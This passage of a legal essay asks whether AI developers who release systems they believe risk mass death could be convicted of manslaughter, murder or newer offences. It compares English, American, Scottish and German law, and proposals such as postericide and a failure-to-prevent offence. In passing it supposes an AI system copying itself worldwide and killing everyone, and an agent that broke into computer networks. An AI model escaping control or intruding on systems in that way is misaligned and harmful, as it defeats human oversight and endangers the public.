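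The history of AI companies should make jurors cautious about this argument. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI each began because their founders didn't trust OpenAI. Each company had a reason to think it would be better than the last, but they can't all be the safest, and the result was four companies racing instead of one.

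The justification also gets weaker as the developer gets further ahead. If a rival is a month behind, she can say that a long pause would lose her the lead. But if she tells investors that her company is two years ahead, a jury could fairly ask whether she used those two years to make the system safer.

### Stopping alone

Some developers say stopping would be pointless because AI will arrive anyway. Häggström quotes Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He thinks this attitude helps explain the race, but that an explanation "is not automatically an excuse". He compares the attitude, combined with commercial pressure, to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

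If stopping would achieve nothing, the developer can't be faulted for failing to save the world by resigning, but that doesn't give her a reason to continue. A baker who knows that his flour may be poisonous can't justify selling the bread by pointing out that the shop next door uses the same flour. A developer who believes she is safer than her rivals can say she is reducing the risk, but the baker is only earning money that his neighbour would otherwise earn.

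Instead of stopping alone, a developer can also ask for rules that would stop everyone. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the motion describes the defendants as having "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier also invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. An executive who supports a general slowdown could consistently oppose an order against one company, because its rivals would be free to carry on. Opposing a rule that bound every company equally would be much harder to explain.

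The developer's best defence is that a specific rival would probably do worse, that her presence does not speed the rival up, and that she uses any lead she has to make her system safer. If she has good evidence for all three claims, a jury might acquit her even at a 25% risk of catastrophe. If she relies instead on medical or financial benefits, or argues that stopping would be pointless, the jury would probably find the risk unreasonable.

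### American murder by extreme indifference

Many American states treat a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. This is also known as depraved-heart murder. The Model Penal Code classes such killings as murder, along with purposeful and knowing ones. The risk must still be unjustifiable, so the developer's reasons for taking it matter here too.

*Commonwealth v. Malone* is the classic case. Malone, a young man, pointed a revolver at his friend and pulled the trigger three times. One of the gun's five chambers was loaded, so the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania put the risk of death at 60% or more. That figure was the court's, and Malone himself said he had expected all three pulls to be harmless. A developer who publishes a 60% estimate has foreseen much more than Malone admitted to foreseeing.

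The court also added up the risks of three separate pulls, which it was natural to treat as one act because they came seconds apart in a single game. An English court would be reluctant to add up the risks of three separate AI releases.

A risk below 60% can be enough. California's Supreme Court said in *People v. Reyes* (2023) that this kind of murder requires an act with a high degree of probability of causing death. Yet since *People v. Watson* (1981), prosecutors in California have been able to charge drunk drivers who kill with murder, although the great majority of drunk journeys end without a death. Courts seem to care less about the percentage than about whether the driver knew the conduct endangered life and went ahead anyway. That counts against developers, many of whom work in California. A 25% chance of killing even one person is far higher than the risk of a death on a typical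 drunk journey.

The developer's best answer is that extreme indifference describes an attitude as well as a risk. Malone was playing a game, and a drunk driver wants to get home. The developer, by contrast, has hired safety researchers and warned the public, which an indifferent person would be unlikely to do. If her precautions were real, this argument might well reduce murder to manslaughter. It would help her much less if she had overruled the safety researchers to meet a launch date.

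### Wicked recklessness in Scotland

Scots law also allows a murder conviction without an intention to kill, if the killer showed "wicked recklessness". Traditionally, this means a disposition so depraved that the person does not care about the consequences. Lesser unlawful killings are culpable homicide, which is roughly equivalent to manslaughter.

Two cases show how uncertain the boundary is. In *HM Advocate v Purcell* (2007), a man driving very dangerously killed a child on a pedestrian crossing. The High Court held that this could not be murder, because he had not meant to injure anyone. In *Petto v HM Advocate* (2011), a man who had stabbed someone to death set fire to the flat to destroy the evidence, and a woman elsewhere in the building died. He had not meant to injure her either, but the court refused to let him withdraw his guilty plea to her murder, because anyone who sets a serious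 fire in a block of flats knows that it may well kill the neighbours.

*Purcell* helps the developer, since she does not mean to hurt anyone. *Petto* suggests that this may not protect her if the danger to other people is great and obvious enough. At 99% she looks much more like the man who set the fire. At 25% a Scottish court could decide either way, but the word "wicked" helps her more than a numerical test would, because it lets jurors consider whether she was trying to do something good and how hard she tried to prevent the deaths.

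### Acceptance in German law

German criminal law recognises intent and negligence, but no separate category of recklessness between them. The lowest form of intent is *dolus eventualis*, according to *Subjective Imputation and Lay Attribution of Criminal Responsibility and Blameworthiness*, a project description from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. A person kills with *dolus eventualis* if they recognise that death is possible and not entirely remote, and accept it or reconcile themselves to it for the sake of their goal. If they seriously trust, rather than vaguely hope, that nobody will die, they are only consciously negligent.

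German law accepts the acceptance argument that failed in England. A high probability of death is strong but not conclusive evidence that someone accepted it. In principle, a developer who puts the risk at 10% and tells a friend that superintelligence would be worth human extinction could be an intentional killer, while one who puts it at 25% and sincerely trusts her safety plan might not be.

In Germany's best-known recent example, two men raced each other through red lights along the Kurfürstendamm, a main shopping street in Berlin, on the night of 1 February 2016. One of them hit another car at 160 km/h or more and killed its 69-year-old driver. A Berlin court convicted both men of murder in 2017.

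The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions in 2018. The Berlin court had found that the men accepted a fatal crash when they entered the last junction, but by then they could no longer avoid one. Intent has to exist while a person can still act on it. So a court must look at what a developer believed when she decided to train or release the system. If she put the risk at 25% then, and only realised that everyone was going to die once the system was already copying itself around the world, the later realisation would not make her an intentional killer.

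In its 2018 ruling, the Federal Court also said that the Berlin court had paid too little attention to the danger to the drivers themselves. Someone who would probably die in a crash has a reason to trust that there won't be one. A developer could say the same about extinction, because it would kill her and her family along with everyone else. The argument is a good one, but in 2020, after a second trial, the Federal Court upheld the murder conviction of the driver who hit the car. It accepted that he had thought himself fairly safe inside his own car while knowing that the people in other cars were not.

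The same 2020 decision overturned the other man's murder conviction. He had agreed to race, but the evidence did not show that the two had agreed to kill anyone. In 2021 a Berlin court convicted him of attempted murder instead. A race between AI companies would likewise not make each company's leaders responsible for deaths caused by another's system. But *dolus eventualis* is enough for attempted murder in Germany, whereas recklessness is not in England. A German prosecutor who could prove acceptance would therefore not need a death to charge attempted murder.

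At 25%, the case would depend on how serious the developer's trust was. She expects people to survive, which helps, but a court would ask what that expectation rested on. A tested method of control would support it much better than a general feeling that things tend to work out. At 60%, she would struggle to show serious trust, because it is hard to trust seriously in something you think probably won't happen.

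### Four developers in each system

The table compares developers who believe their next system has a 10%, 25%, 60% or 99% chance of killing people. It assumes that people die, that the prosecution can prove causation, and that a jury rejects the developer's reasons for taking the risk. The answers are estimates, since no court has decided a case like this.

| System | 10% | 25% | 60% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
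| England, present law | Manslaughter | Manslaughter | Manslaughter | Murder arguable, if death was also virtually certain in fact |
| England, 2026 proposals | Reckless manslaughter | Reckless manslaughter | Reckless manslaughter | First-degree murder arguable, if the *Woollin* test carries over |
| American states with extreme-indifference murder | Manslaughter, possibly murder | Murder quite possible | Murder likely | Murder, as a knowing killing |
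| Scotland | Culpable homicide | Culpable homicide, possibly murder | Murder arguable | Murder likely |
| Germany | Negligent killing, unless she accepted the deaths | Depends on how seriously she trusted that nobody would die | Intentional killing likely | Intentional killing |

The legal systems differ most in how they treat the developer at 60%. In England she is in the same category as the developer at 10%, while an American or German court might well convict her of the most serious kind of killing. If English law is too lenient to anyone in the table, it is too lenient to her. Creating a middle category for extreme recklessness would be more honest than stretching "intention" to cover someone who didn't want the deaths and wasn't sure they would happen.

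### Offences that do not need a death

All these categories have a drawback when the risk is extinction, because the prosecution has to wait for somebody to be killed. The German attempt is an exception, but it requires proof that the developer accepted the deaths. Many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment, which does not require any injury. Under the Model Penal Code's version, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury. Firing a gun towards a house is a typical example, and building a bridge with materials the builder knows are too weak might be another.

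A company that releases a powerful AI system it can't control looks somewhat like the careless bridge builder. But bridges have fallen down before, and courts are used to punishing dangerous behaviour of a kind that has already killed people, whereas no AI system has ever come close to killing everyone. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular system put people in danger, and the defence could call distinguished experts to say that it did not. The developer's own 25% estimate would help the prosecution show what she believed, but it would be weaker evidence that the danger was real.

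The offence is also usually minor. Under the Code it is a misdemeanour, even when the conduct risks human extinction, and California has no general offence of this kind. A prosecutor would have a better chance with a smaller, more familiar danger, such as a company giving an AI agent access to a hospital's systems when it knew the agent had broken into computer networks.

England has a more serious offence that might apply. Since 2022, a statutory crime of public nuisance has covered anyone who intentionally or recklessly creates a risk of serious harm to the public, with a maximum sentence of ten years. A defendant with a reasonable excuse is not guilty, so developers could again raise the arguments about medicine and rivals. Prosecutors would also again find it difficult to prove that the danger was real.

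Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns liability for aiding another person's crime, which is a separate question from those above. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, an April 2026 announcement from the Florida Attorney General's Office, says that prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten harm and on reporting possible crimes to the police.

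The criminal investigation was still under way in September, when Rohrer (2026) reported in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* that Uthmeier also wanted new criminal penalties for AI companies. The request to restrict OpenAI's development of new models is part of a separate civil lawsuit that Florida filed in June. A successful criminal investigation might establish when a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a killer, but it would not settle whether anyone may run a 25% risk of extinction.

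The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon has proposed a crime aimed at that risk. In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), she argued that international law should recognise "postericide", which a person would commit by systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. A person could commit the crime without causing any deaths, and recklessness would be enough, whereas the International Criminal Court usually requires virtual certainty.

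Postericide describes what worries people about AI developers far better than murder does. A developer who puts the risk at 25% could be guilty of it even if she neither wanted the deaths nor was sure they would happen. But it is hard to decide what conduct is "fit" to cause near extinction. If the word means that the conduct could in fact do so, specialists would disagree about nearly every AI system. If it means only that the developer thought so, the crime would apply most readily to people who take the danger seriously and say so, while someone who built the same system without considering the risk would escape. An international court would also need governments to hand over the leaders of some of their most valuable companies.

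Darryl Slabe, a researcher on liability for advanced AI, has a more practical proposal, which would not require proof of what anybody believed. It follows a British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system, even if only for internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

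Slabe rejects the simpler solution of treating an AI system as an employee so that the company is responsible for the system's crimes. Most crimes require a guilty mind, which an AI system doesn't have, and the quality of the company's safeguards would make no difference to its liability. Slabe also rejects criminal liability without fault, because it would punish careful companies along with careless ones and weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses.

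Under this offence, a court could examine a company's safeguards after a serious hack, long before a catastrophe. An executive who had publicly said there was a 25% chance of disaster could hardly argue that light precautions were reasonable. Slabe thinks that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about", which seems optimistic when nobody knows what adequate precautions against superintelligence would be. The offence also requires some harm to have happened already, so there would be no trial if a company's first serious accident killed everyone. Only the company would be convicted, so the offence doesn't settle what the developer herself has done wrong.
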